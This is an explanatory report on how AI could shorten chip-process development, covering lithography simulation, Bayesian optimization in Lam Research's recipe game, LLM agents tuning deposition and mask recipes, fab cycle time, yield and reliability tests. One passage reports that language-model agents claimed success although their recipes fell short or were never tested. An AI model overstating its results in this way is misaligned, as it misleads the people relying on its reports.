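To correct a mask for blur, software has to predict how the mask will print. GPUs suit this work, known as computational lithography, because they can calculate many parts of the image at once. *PRISM* (2026), a study of chips that guide light, compares neural networks that predict the printed pattern. For patterns written with an electron beam, the predicted and reference shapes overlapped by more than 99 percent. For 193 nm lithography, the overlap was between 87 and 96 percent for two of the network types. Masks that software has already corrected are especially hard for the networks to predict, because their patterns can look quite different from those the networks were trained on.

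Device models predict how a transistor will behave, given its materials and defects. Applied Materials' program Ginestra combines measurements with atomic simulations to estimate how much transistors will vary and how reliable they will be. NVIDIA says engineers can now run thousands of virtual experiments with it, but gives no figures for how well the predictions match finished transistors. A device model can be useful without being exact, as when simulations pointed Intel towards metal gates.

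Applied Materials also models entire fabs to improve their layout and find bottlenecks. Such a model can shorten the wait between steps, but it does not predict whether the transistors will work. Predicting that would require a chain of accurate models for hundreds of steps, and the errors add up. Suppose a model has a 99.9 percent chance of correctly predicting whether each step in a 500-step process will work. If the errors are independent, it has only a 61 percent chance of getting all 500 right (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

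### Whether simulation can replace wafers

A simulation includes only what its builders put into it. An unknown contaminant in a gas line will not appear in the results, however fast the computer is. Neither will flaws that depend on how a film was made, such as the gaps in Intel's early hafnium oxide films. Yang (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, points out that a material's stability is closely tied to its defects and disorder, which depend heavily on how it is made.

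Machines also change over time. Residue builds up on chamber walls and parts wear out, so the same recipe can give different results a month later. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) analyses about 14 production runs of one light-sensitive transistor and finds that roughly half the variation in its amplification was between runs. A model given only the recipe would miss most of that half. Engineers can recover some of the missing information from the machine's sensors, a method called virtual metrology. *Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (2026) explains that a growing gap between predicted and intended results can be an early sign that a machine is drifting. But training these models also requires measured wafers.

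Interactions between two process steps separated by hundreds of others are probably the hardest to predict, because a correct model of either step alone can fail to capture them.

These are good reasons to expect that engineers will always need some wafers, but weaker reasons to expect that they will need as many as today. A simulation only has to rule out enough bad options to make each run more useful, and Jia and colleagues needed only about ten images to turn a poor simulator into a good one for a given recipe. AI could also compare each surprising result with thousands of simulations to find the likely cause. The benefit would come later in the reconstruction case, because the AI would start with no measurements from its new machines and would have to spend its first runs collecting them.

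To illustrate with invented numbers how much time simulation could save, suppose a new process takes 12 rounds of changes, each with 90 days in the fab, 5 days of simulation and 5 days of analysis. Final testing then takes 360 days, and simulation does not shorten it.

| Change | Rounds | Total time | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1,560 days | 1 |
| Simulation takes two hours instead of five days | 12 | 1,501 days | 1.04 |
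| Better prediction halves the rounds | 6 | 960 days | 1.6 |
| Half the rounds, with almost instant simulation and analysis | 6 | about 900 days | 1.7 |
| Perfect prediction, with one run to confirm it | 1 | about 450 days | 3.5 |

Making the computer 60 times as fast saves only 4 percent of the total time, while halving the rounds saves 38 percent. Once the rounds are halved and the computing and analysis take almost no time, 900 days remain. Wafers spend 540 of those days moving through the fab, and final tests take the other 360. To save more, the AI would have to reduce the number of rounds further, get wafers through the fab faster or find a quicker way to test them.

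## Tuning a process step with engineers, algorithms and AI agents

Engineers typically test about a hundred recipes to get one step of a chip process to work. Algorithms and AI agents have needed far fewer on some simulated machines. But when researchers tried an algorithm on a real machine that cuts wafers into chips, it took about as long as an engineer and used slightly more wafers. It mainly saved the engineer's time.

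### Why recipes are hard to find

Nearly half of the hundreds of steps in a chip process use a plasma, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), a study by the equipment maker Lam Research. The study examined an etching step whose recipe has 11 settings: the pressure, two power levels, five gas flows, two settings for how the power pulses, and the wafer's temperature. If each setting had only 20 possible values, there would be 20¹¹, or about 200 trillion, recipes. The total depends on how finely one divides each setting. The abstract of an APS talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, gives more than 100 trillion, while another talk abstract, from MRS (2024), gives about 10²⁰.

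Engineers cannot tune the settings one at a time, because the settings interact. Fluorocarbon gases, for example, etch the silicon dioxide and also leave a Teflon-like film that protects the mask and the walls of the hole. Too much film can stop the etching, and adding oxygen reduces the film. A change to one gas flow may therefore require changes to several other settings.

Each trial on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so testing even a million recipes would cost over $1 billion. Chess programs improved by playing huge numbers of games at almost no cost, but nobody can afford to run that many wafer trials to develop a recipe.

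### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a method for choosing experiments when each one is expensive. It works as follows:

1. Run a few trials, often with random settings.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which typically assumes that similar settings give similar results. For every untested recipe, it gives a predicted result and an uncertainty, which is smaller close to earlier trials.
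3. Score the untested recipes with a formula that rewards both a good prediction and a large uncertainty.
4. Run the trial with the highest score, add its result to the data and return to step 2.

One common formula, which Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe, is

score = predicted result + w × uncertainty

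where w sets how much the search favors the unknown. Suppose the model predicts a quality of 80, give or take 2, for recipe A, and 74, give or take 10, for recipe B. With w = 1, A scores 82 and B scores 84, so the algorithm tries B. If B turns out to have a quality of 70, the model lowers its predictions for similar recipes and becomes more certain about them, and the next trial probably goes to A. With w = 0, the algorithm would have tried A first and might never have explored the region around B.

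### The Lam Research process game

Kanarik and colleagues turned recipe development into a game to compare people and algorithms on the same task. Players had to etch a hole about 200 nm wide and 2,500 nm deep into silicon dioxide. Each recipe had to meet six targets at once, for the hole's depth, three measures of its width, the etching speed and the amount of mask left at the end. A simulator replaced the etching machine and returned measurements and a cross-section image for each recipe. Players paid $1,000 per recipe and another $1,000 per batch, prices based on real costs. When the researchers tested 35,000 random recipes, only about 0.003 percent, or roughly one, met all the targets.

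Six process engineers with doctorates played the game, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They relied on physics and experience, and 95 percent of the time they changed only one or two settings at a time. All made fast progress at first but slowed near the target, where they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000.

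Three versions of Bayesian optimization then made 100 attempts each, starting from 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. They beat the best engineer in only 13 of the 300 attempts, and 11 of those wins came from the version that used a Gaussian process. The researchers normally stopped an attempt once it had cost $105,000, but let one continue until it succeeded, at $739,000. In Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, Kanarik explained that the algorithms did poorly early on because they had no information about which recipes to rule out.

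Next, in *Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024), the researchers gave the algorithms the best engineer's results up to a certain point and restricted the search to ranges the engineer considered promising. From then on, the algorithm chose every trial. The restriction alone raised a random recipe's chance of success about 90-fold, to 0.27 percent. At the best handover point, the strongest algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, including the cost of the engineer's trials. It cost less than the engineer's own $105,000 in 99 percent of attempts.

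The total cost forms a V when plotted against the amount of data the engineer provides. On the left side, the algorithms have too little data. At the earliest of the five handover points, they beat the engineer in only 20 to 43 percent of attempts. On the right side, the engineer has already paid for many trials near the target. Experience helps less there, and the algorithms, which change many settings at once, choose better. Fried (2023) notes in *Chips Making Chips* that fine-tuning near the target can take more than half of an engineer's work on a demonstration.

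The game probably makes the handover look easier than it would be in a factory. The researchers found the best point only by trying all five, while an engineer with a new process would have to guess. The simulator also left out the uncontrolled differences between wafers, machines and measurements. However, the game's pricing put the algorithms at a disadvantage. They paid $2,000 per recipe because they submitted one at a time, while the engineers submitted four at a time on average and paid $1,250 per recipe.

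Training on simulations can also give an algorithm a better start. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to imitate a similar etching process and a second, very small one to work backwards from the desired hole to the settings. The second network then needed only five rounds of feedback from a simulated machine. Gu and colleagues compare this with at least 20 rounds for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. But they took both figures from the Lam study instead of repeating the methods on their own test bed, and their five rounds don't include the data used to train the first network. On a real machine, collecting that data could cost more than the engineer's 84 trials.

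If the physics is simple, a few measurements can be enough to tune a process step. *Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025) reports that, in the simplest case it simulated, cross-section images from two experiments could be used to predict how long a deposition step needs to coat a deep, narrow structure, with an error of 5 percent. That case had one main reaction that adds material and one main process that wastes the plasma's reactive particles.

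### Agents that start with some chemistry

Lam's algorithms had no knowledge of etching, but language models learn a lot of published chemistry in training. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews a test in which models had to choose the right gases for growing a requested film in a particular deposition machine. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39 over 30 such tasks, while OpenAI's later model o3 scored 0.96. The models did worse on rare processes and on counterintuitive ones, such as growing a pure metal with a gas that normally makes oxides.

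This suggests that a language model could take over part of the expert's role in the Lam game, such as ruling out hopeless recipes, and leave the fine-tuning to Bayesian optimization. Jia and colleagues combined the two this way to calibrate their etching simulator. Replaying the Lam game with a language model in place of the engineer would test this directly.

In January 2026, Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on o3 and GPT-5 on atomic layer deposition, in which each gas stops reacting once it has covered the surface. The task was to find the shortest doses of the two gases that still give nearly full growth. If the second gas is plentiful, a dose of the first gas lasting t seconds gives

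growth per cycle = full growth × (1 − e^(−kt))

where k measures how fast the gas reacts with the surface. For k = 5 per second, 95 percent of full growth takes 0.6 seconds, and for k = 1 it takes 3 seconds. The agents did not know k and had to infer it from trials in a simulated reactor.

Each model ran ten times on each of five processes, from two different starting points. The agent reported success in all but one of the 200 runs, and the median result was 2 percent below full growth. Most conditions took 10 to 15 trials on average, about as many as human researchers report for such work. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes needed almost ten times as many, but it also had to optimize the time for clearing out each gas. Hints also helped, and one about the gas's pressure reduced the average for one process from 21 trials without hints to 13.

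The agents were less reliable than their reports of success suggest. When GPT-5 started from doses that were much too short for a slow process, its final recipes reached on average only 86 percent of full growth. In one set of ten runs, three ended with a recipe that the agent had never tested. When Yanguas-Gil simulated a faulty process in which growth never stops, agents using o3 recognized the fault in only 14 of 30 runs. The other runs missed it mostly because the agents had not tried long enough doses. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well be more reliable.

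*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a harder kind of recipe, the instructions for software that corrects masks. These recipes can contain thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns, and engineers add more whenever they find a pattern that prints badly. The agent worked on 20 small pieces of a chip layout, ten from the layer that forms transistor gates and ten from the lowest layer of wires. It had ten trials for each piece, all in commercial lithography software, and after each trial it wrote down what it had learned for use in later ones.

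The table gives the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position, averaged over the ten pieces.

| Method | Gate layer | Wire layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
| Best of six other agents | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| VPEvolve without its notes | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Bayesian optimization improved the recipes very little, probably because it could only adjust settings chosen in advance, while the agents could also write new rules. VPEvolve kept most of its advantage without its notes, so most of that advantage must have come from other parts of its design, such as the tools for analysing the layout. The agent used a fairly small language model with 27 billion parameters. But the layouts came from a free 45 nm design kit, far from the leading edge, and nobody printed the results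 on a wafer.

### Trials on real machines

Leeftink and colleagues worked with the machine maker ASMPT to tune an industrial laser that cuts wafers into separate chips. The laser passes over each line three times, first to cut shallow trenches, then to cut through the wafer, and finally to repair the edges. The three passes have 11 settings in total, and the best setting for one pass depends on the others. The algorithm first used quick optical inspections to find settings that did not crack or chip the wafer. After that, technicians began breaking chips to measure their strength, a slow test that uses up material.

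On wafers with finished circuits, the search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer typically needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The search therefore saved no wafers and little or no time, but a technician could run it without an expert.

The algorithm also found a better recipe, which cut 3.25 wafers an hour against 3.01 for the engineer's, or 8 percent more, with chips of similar strength. An engineer then refined the algorithm's recipe and reached 4.03 wafers an hour, 34 percent above the original 3.01. This reverses the order that worked best in the Lam game, where the algorithm came last. One possible reason is that much of the algorithm's search went into avoiding chipped edges, which left the engineer room to increase the speed. Some of the algorithm's settings also contradicted engineers' usual rules, so the engineer started from a recipe that those rules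 would probably have excluded.

In September 2026, Penkov, Fu and colleagues reported in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* that they had given a language-model agent control of a real deposition machine. The machine makes mirrors similar in structure to those for EUV light. The agent had to deposit 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. It wrote the recipes in the machine's programming language, while people loaded the machine and measured the mirrors.

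The agent calculated its first recipe from the laboratory's records, and the layers came out 20 percent too thick. Two mirrors made with this recipe agreed to within 0.8 percent, which showed that the error was systematic. Carbon was building up about 30 percent faster than the records indicated. From the measurements, the agent worked out new deposition rates and a delay of about six seconds before each layer started to grow:

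thickness = rate × (time − 6.07 seconds)

For carbon, this gave 0.0552 nm per second × (103.55 − 6.07) seconds ≈ 5.4 nm. The next mirror was 2.3 percent off, and another correction reduced the error to 0.8 percent, within the 3 percent limit the researchers had set in advance. The language model fees came to $42.28.

The agent missed some problems. A ruthenium layer under the mirror stayed about a third too thin in all four mirrors, although the measurements showed it. One earlier run went through every step with no glass in the machine, because the operator had forgotten to load it and the agent couldn't see this. No engineer wrote a competing recipe for the same software, so the experiment does not show whether the agent needed fewer trials than a person. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software.

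The experiment is a small model of the reconstruction case. Knowing the physics was enough to write a recipe that ran, but the right deposition times depended on the state of the particular machine and could only be found by measurement. Finding them took two corrections in this experiment.

### Money, time and engineers

AI can reduce the number of trials, make each trial cheaper or take over the engineer's work. Each affects development time differently.

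The Lam game measured cost, and halving the cost does not halve the time. The best engineer's $105,000 would pay for 84 recipes in 21 rounds of four. If the engineer hands over to the algorithm after 24 recipes in six rounds, which cost $30,000, the remaining $22,000 of the combined method's $52,000 pays for 11 more recipes, run one at a time. The total falls from 84 recipes to 35, but only from 21 rounds to 17.

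Each round can take days. According to Gottscho, taking electron-microscope images of deep holes takes 12 to 120 hours, and processing them takes another 1 to 24 hours. With half an hour of preparation per round, 21 rounds would take 12 to 126 days and 17 rounds 10 to 102 days, plus etching time. An algorithm that proposes several recipes at once, as in the laser experiment, would further reduce the number of rounds. Faster measurement might help even more. Lam hopes that measuring the hole's shape during the process could make each round 100 times as fast, but this would require new instruments.

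According to Gottscho, a real trial costs $1,000 and takes half a day, while a simulated one costs 11 cents and takes eight minutes. A neural network that imitates the simulator needs about a thousandth of a second per trial. But setting up Lam's simulator for this kind of etch took about $100,000 of work, roughly what the best engineer spent on the whole game. Simulation pays off mainly if engineers can reuse the simulator for many similar recipes, or if AI can set up new ones for much less.

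The game left out salaries, so its figures don't measure the value of the engineer's time. With cheap AI workers, that time could be the largest saving. Every process step could have its own experienced engineer at all hours, and no result would have to wait for someone to look at it. But if the machines and microscopes are already busy around the clock, extra engineers can only help by choosing better trials.

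### From one step to a thousand

A leading-edge process can have 1,000 steps or more. If every step were as hard as the one in the Lam game, and AI saved $53,000 on each, it would save $53 million over 1,000 steps. The time savings would not add up in the same way, because teams with enough machines can tune all the steps at once. Saving 20 days on every step would then bring the whole process forward by 20 days at most.

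Steps also affect one another, so a recipe can meet all its own targets and still cause problems hundreds of steps later. Li and colleagues note a similar problem in mask correction, where a new rule for one pattern can interfere with existing rules. Engineers cannot test every combination, because even one $1,000 trial for each of the 499,500 pairs in a thousand-step process would cost about $500 million.

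To see how much these interactions matter, suppose that each time engineers tune a step, they have to retune r other steps on average. The first round covers 1,000 steps, the second 1,000 × r, the third 1,000 × r², and so on. The total number of tunings is 1,000 / (1 − r) if r is less than 1, but if r is 1 or more, the work never ends.

| Steps to retune after each change (r) | Total tunings | Further rounds until less than one step is left |
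|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 66 |

These values of r are invented, and the real value probably varies a lot between processes. With r = 0.9, an AI that halved the number of trials per tuning would halve the total number of trials, but the process would still need all 66 further rounds. An AI that predicted side effects well enough to lower r from 0.9 to 0.8 would also halve the total number of trials, and it would cut the further rounds to 31. Because the rounds must happen one after another, predicting how steps interact could save more time overall than tuning each step faster.

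## Wafer cycle time, yield and reliability testing

Engineers can tune each step separately, but they have to run wafers through the whole process to find out whether the steps work together. This takes roughly three to four months for leading-edge chips. Wafers spend much of that time waiting for machines, so a research project with machines to spare could get results sooner. It would still need many wafers to find rare defects, and further tests to show that the chips will last for years.

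### From bare wafer to finished wafer

Wafers usually travel through a fab in lots of 25, in sealed boxes that hang from an overhead rail. In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* put the number of steps in an advanced process at 600 to 1,000 or more. In 2021, the US Semiconductor Industry Association put it at up to 1,400, in a statement quoted by the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives a figure of about 5,000, perhaps because it counts smaller operations separately.

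A lot returns to the same kinds of machine for each new layer, so fabs measure their speed in days per mask layer. Robert Leachman, a professor at Berkeley who studies chip factories, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs average 1 to 1.5 days and that the best need 0.8. EmbeddedRelated compares several other published figures and settles on one to two days. Without EUV, chipmakers expected a 7 nm process to need 80 to 85 layers. At one day each:

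80 layers × 1 day = 80 days

365 days / 80 days ≈ 4.6 full learning cycles a year

This leaves no time for analysing the results or deciding what to change. If the change affects a printed pattern, the fab also needs a new mask, which mask makers expected to take nine or ten days at these nodes. EUV saves time because one exposure can replace several, and an ASML manager estimated it would cut at least a month from a 7 nm process. But later nodes have added steps, and *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical cycle time for 2 nm.

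Shang-Yi Chiang ran research and development at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC around 2000. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), he estimates that a new generation then took about six learning cycles. Today's more complicated processes may need more. The table shows how long six cycles would take at different speeds, including two targets of the Japanese start-up Rapidus.

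| Speed | Days per cycle | Cycles per year | Time for six cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 2 nm process | 120 | 3.0 | 2 years |
| 80 layers at one day each | 80 | 4.6 | 16 months |
| Rapidus' target for ordinary lots | 50 | 7.3 | 10 months |
| Rapidus' target for priority lots | 15 | 24 | 3 months |

### Why wafers wait

Waiting between steps is the largest part of cycle time, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Chipmaking machines are so expensive that fabs keep them as busy as possible, and busy machines have queues. In the simplest textbook model, lots arrive at one machine at random and take varying times to process. The average time a lot spends there, including the wait, is

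time at the machine = processing time / (1 − share of time the machine is busy)

A wafer lot spends twice its processing time at the machine if the machine is busy half the time, and ten times its processing time if the machine is busy 90 percent of the time. Real queues are usually shorter because several machines share the work, but they also grow steeply as a fab approaches full capacity.

A fab can therefore cut its cycle time by making fewer wafers. A commercial fab would lose too much revenue by doing this, but a research project that values fast results over cheap wafers could buy extra machines and leave them idle part of the time. Getting extra machines would be hardest in the reconstruction case, where the AI has to build every machine first.

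Better scheduling can also shorten cycle time. A fab's average cycle time equals the number of lots in the fab divided by the number it starts per month, so a fab that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. If it could keep starting 4,000 a month while holding only 6,000, its cycle time would fall to six weeks. TSMC already uses scheduling software to get more out of its machines, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company did not disclose the results.

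### Getting results sooner

A priority lot goes to the front of every queue. Other lots then wait longer, so a fab can speed up only a few lots this way.

Engineers can also run a short loop, which includes only the steps they want to study. At one day per layer, a ten-layer experiment takes ten days, so they could run 36 a year. Rapidus had results from working 2 nm transistors 12 days after its first lot started, according to Converge Digest. This was presumably possible because engineers can measure a transistor before the chip has all its wiring. But short loops miss any problem that involves a step they leave out.

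Engineers can also divide a lot into groups and treat each differently. With 24 wafers, they can test all eight combinations of three settings that each have two values, using three wafers per combination. With more lots they can test more settings, and AI could help choose the most useful combinations.

Parallel experiments help less when one experiment depends on the result of another. If engineers start a new lot every week, they eventually get results every week, but each result comes from a decision they made 80 days earlier. If a result suggests a new idea, they have to wait another 80 days to see how it works in the full process.

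Rapidus wants to shorten the cycle by processing every wafer individually. In most fabs, wafers move in groups called lots. Some machines, such as furnaces, process many wafers at once, so lots wait until there are enough wafers to fill the machine. Moving wafers in lots also causes delays at machines that process one wafer at a time. Leachman gives the example of a lithography machine that needs one minute per wafer but holds the whole lot for 45 minutes.

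Slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus show a simulation from 2000 in which processing wafers individually reduced cycle time by 40 percent, or by 60 percent if lots also shrank from 25 wafers to 13. These reductions would shorten a 120-day process to 72 or 48 days, the latter close to Rapidus' target of 50. Processing wafers individually also allows small experiments. In a press release, Rapidus (2025) describes adjusting a step for one wafer, inspecting that wafer and, if the change worked, applying it to later wafers.

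According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, the drawbacks of Rapidus's approach are more expensive equipment, fewer wafers per hour on some machines, and possibly longer cycle times. Rapidus plans mass production for 2027, so it has yet to show that it can reach its targets in a busy fab.

### TSMC's night shifts

Research wafers also sit idle when no engineers are on shift. Chiang recalls other chipmakers asking him how TSMC could develop a generation in one to one and a half years when they needed two. He replied that his research engineers worked three shifts, so their wafers moved 24 hours a day instead of eight. If a generation took six cycles, each cycle would have taken TSMC two to three months and its competitors four.

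Chiang admits that a threefold speedup is an exaggeration, because night shifts are less effective. The development times he mentions imply a factor of 1.3 to 2, and other differences between the companies may explain part of that speedup.

TSMC used the same method for its 10 nm process. Liu (2014), in *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal*, reports that more than 400 researchers in its "Night Hawk Program" worked in three shifts, for 30 percent more base pay and 50 percent larger bonuses. (Citing the Wall Street Journal, Electronic Design's *TSMC pressured as it pursues 16-nm technology* also describes a new overnight shift of hundreds of engineers, but connects it with the 16 nm process.)

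Staff time probably helped limit the pace, since TSMC would hardly have paid for night shifts if only the machines had mattered. It is unclear how much time the night shifts saved. Liu gives 2016 as the planned start of 10 nm production, but TSMC's annual report for 2013 had already named that year.

Digital AI workers could staff a night shift at every research fab, though a company that already works around the clock would gain less. Chiang also credits TSMC's speed to equipment engineers who would come in at two in the morning to repair a machine. AI would need robots to replace them.

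### Yield

When a wafer is finished, the fab tests every chip on it. If defects land at random, the share of chips without any is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area, counting only those that would ruin a chip. A × D is the average number of defects per chip, and the formula gives the probability that a chip has none.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
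|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 61% | 90% |
| 8 cm² | 2% | 45% |

Each of the two dies in NVIDIA's Blackwell is about 8 cm². If a wafer held 60 of them, only about one would work at the higher defect density, compared with 27 at the lower density. A process can therefore be good enough for small phone chips long before it is good enough for large AI chips. Real yields are often better than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits that can replace faulty ones.

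The last improvements in yield are slow because the remaining defects are rare. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps that contribute equally to a density of 0.1 serious defects per cm². Each step then adds 0.0001 defects per cm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 cm², so each step causes about one defect in every 14 wafers. To see ten defects from one step, engineers would have to examine about 140 wafers. In practice, a few bad steps usually cause most of the defects at first, and those steps are easier to find.

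Work on yield starts years before volume production. For its 10 nm process, TSMC planned to start yield work in 2014, a year after development began and two years before volume production. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, its engineers were already working on yield for A14, which Tom's Hardware expects to enter high-volume production in late 2028. Engineers have to repeat some of the work for each new product. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that it takes around 24 weeks to perfect the process for a chip and raise its yield and output.

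TSMC began mass production at 2 nm in the fourth quarter of 2025 and says yield is improving faster than it did at 3 nm, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). The company gave no defect densities, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It planned to start production in five 2 nm fabs in 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that pooling their data may speed up learning, since a rare defect would appear about five times as often in five fabs as in one. AI could analyse the pooled data at once, but the five fabs would still have to be built and supplied.

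### Tracing defects and what AI has added

When yield drops, engineers usually look first for a pattern in where the bad chips are on the wafer. A ring of bad chips may point to uneven etching, and a line of them to a scratch. Engineers then check whether the bad wafers all went through the same machine, perhaps just after maintenance. They may cut open a failed chip and examine it under an electron microscope. Finally, they change the suspected step and run more wafers to see whether the defect disappears.

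*DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (Hu, Marandi and Modarres, 2026) measured how much AI could speed up the search. The study used six months of records from a fab running a roughly 40 nm process. The records covered 117 lots, each with about 1,300 steps and more than 3,200 monitored signals.

The researchers compared three methods. In the conventional one, software raises an alarm when a signal crosses a fixed limit, and engineers investigate. The second gives a language model access to relevant documents. The third is a hybrid in which engineers write rules linking possible causes to their effects. When the rules leave several explanations open, the software uses a language model to interpret maintenance notes and past cases.

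| Average time from the start of the fault | Conventional | Language model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detection | 7.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| To finding the root cause | 15.2 hours | 8.9 hours | 4.7 hours |

The hybrid also cut the time engineers spent sorting through each event from 72 minutes to 18. In one case, it detected that one electrical measurement was falling while another, related to oxide thickness, was rising, though both were still within their limits. It listed several possible causes, and within six hours engineers checked the temperature control of a gas supply. The researchers estimate that this prevented a yield loss of about 10 percent.

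Finding the cause 10.5 hours sooner saves only about 0.5 percent of an 80-day run. Earlier detection could matter more, because a faulty machine can ruin an experiment that has already spent two months in the fab. Earlier detection also protects production. In a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, about 430 reach any given step in the 6.2 hours the hybrid saves, though they are usually split among several machines.

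The figures come from one old process, and Hu works for a company named after the method. Experienced engineers also have to write and maintain the rules, which could be a lot of work for a new process. A newer language model might need fewer rules.

Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, built an agent to help engineers at the German chipmaker Infineon investigate failed chips. It searches the company's past cases and internal wiki, then suggests causes or further tests. The best version scored 3.6 out of 5 on 15 questions, but it ran on the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which also graded the answers. Mixtral is now very old, so the score is a weak guide to what current AI could do. The paper's more relevant finding today is that the answers depended more on clear questions and available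 information than on changes to the agent.

Much of that information is secret. In September 2026, a manager at the memory maker Micron described a live system that finds both known and new defect patterns on wafers. Micron gave no figures for the system's accuracy. The manager said that only 20 percent of the data behind the company's models is public, according to *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026). In the reconstruction case, AI would have to start without the other 80 percent.

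TSMC has reported that using AI to compare and adjust the settings of newly installed machines cut the time needed to approve them for production by more than 20 percent.

### Reliability tests

A chip that works when it leaves the fab can still fail later. Insulators collect defects until current breaks through them, and the current in a narrow wire can gradually push metal atoms out of place. How fast a chip ages depends on flaws that vary with how the fab made each film. Engineers cannot reliably calculate this for a new material, so they have to observe chips as they age.

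Heat speeds up many of these processes. In the usual model, named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius, atoms or charges must get over an energy barrier before any damage occurs, and at higher temperatures they do so more often. The acceleration factor is

e^[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E is the height of the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant (0.0000862 electronvolts per kelvin) and the temperatures are in kelvins above absolute zero. For a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that runs at 55°C (328 K) and a test at 125°C (398 K):

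(0.7 / 0.0000862) × (1/328 − 1/398) ≈ 4.36

e^4.36 ≈ 78

A test of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, therefore stands for 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years.

The result depends heavily on the barrier. If the barrier is really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22, and the same test is equivalent to less than three years of use. For a new material, engineers have to estimate the barrier by testing at several temperatures.

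Raising the test temperature from 125°C to 150°C would shorten an equivalent test from 1,000 hours to 300. But the extra heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, which might lead engineers to reject a good material. It can also hide failures that would happen in normal use. Films shrink by different amounts as they cool after deposition, which puts them under stress, and heating them again can relieve stress that would have caused a crack.

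Even a well-designed test can miss a problem. For its 0.18-micrometre (180 nm) process, TSMC switched to a wiring insulator that could be applied as a liquid, which made it cheaper and flatter than the old one. Chiang recalls that it passed all the reliability tests, but chips began to fail once production reached high volume. His engineers worked through the holidays to bring back the old insulator, and the process was late. Texas Instruments had the same problem with the material. For the next major generation, TSMC avoided liquid-applied insulators, while IBM chose one and, according to Chiang, also ran into reliability problems.

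Tests miss such failures partly because their samples are small. Suppose one chip in 1,000 has a flaw that makes it fail early. A test of 200 chips has an 82 percent chance of including no flawed chips (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), but among a million chips sold, about 1,000 would fail early. AI could have spotted the insulator problem sooner if both companies had shared their results.

Cars require especially reliable chips. TSMC finished qualifying a 3 nm process for them only in 2025, its fourth year of volume production at 3 nm. Part of that delay may be due to when carmakers wanted the process and when TSMC adapted it, so the delay doesn't show how long the tests took.

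### Could models shorten the tests?

Engineers can sometimes predict when a chip will fail by measuring how a transistor's turn-on voltage drifts and extrapolating. The drift often grows roughly as a small power of time. Suppose it reaches 10 millivolts after 100 hours. After ten years, it will reach 39 millivolts if the exponent is 0.2 and 54 millivolts if it is 0.25. If the circuit tolerates 50 millivolts, the chip passes in the first case and fails in the second.

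Better models could estimate the exponent from less data, especially for familiar materials. AI could also design test structures that age in informative ways and start testing them while engineers were still working on yield. But no model could predict a type of failure that had not begun to show in the measurements and that nobody had thought to include in the model.

Making new wafers takes longer than the ageing test. If a chip fails after 1,000 hours of ageing, engineers have to change the process, wait 80 days for new wafers and then test for another 42 days. Three rounds of this take about a year. Halving each ageing test would save 63 days across the three rounds, while getting the material right the first time would save 244 days.

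Chipmakers can also save time by starting production before the tests are finished. They already do this on a limited scale, a practice called risk production. An AI project that used the chips in its own data centres could go further, because it could monitor every chip and replace those that failed. But a hidden flaw might ruin months of output.

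## Building the machines and the factories

Engineers can run wafers and ageing tests only once they have a working fab. A new fab takes about two years to build, not counting permits. All its EUV machines have to come from ASML, which can make about 65 standard ones a year. In the reconstruction case, AI would have to build the fab and its machines itself, along with many of the tools needed to make those machines.

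### What a fab contains and what it costs

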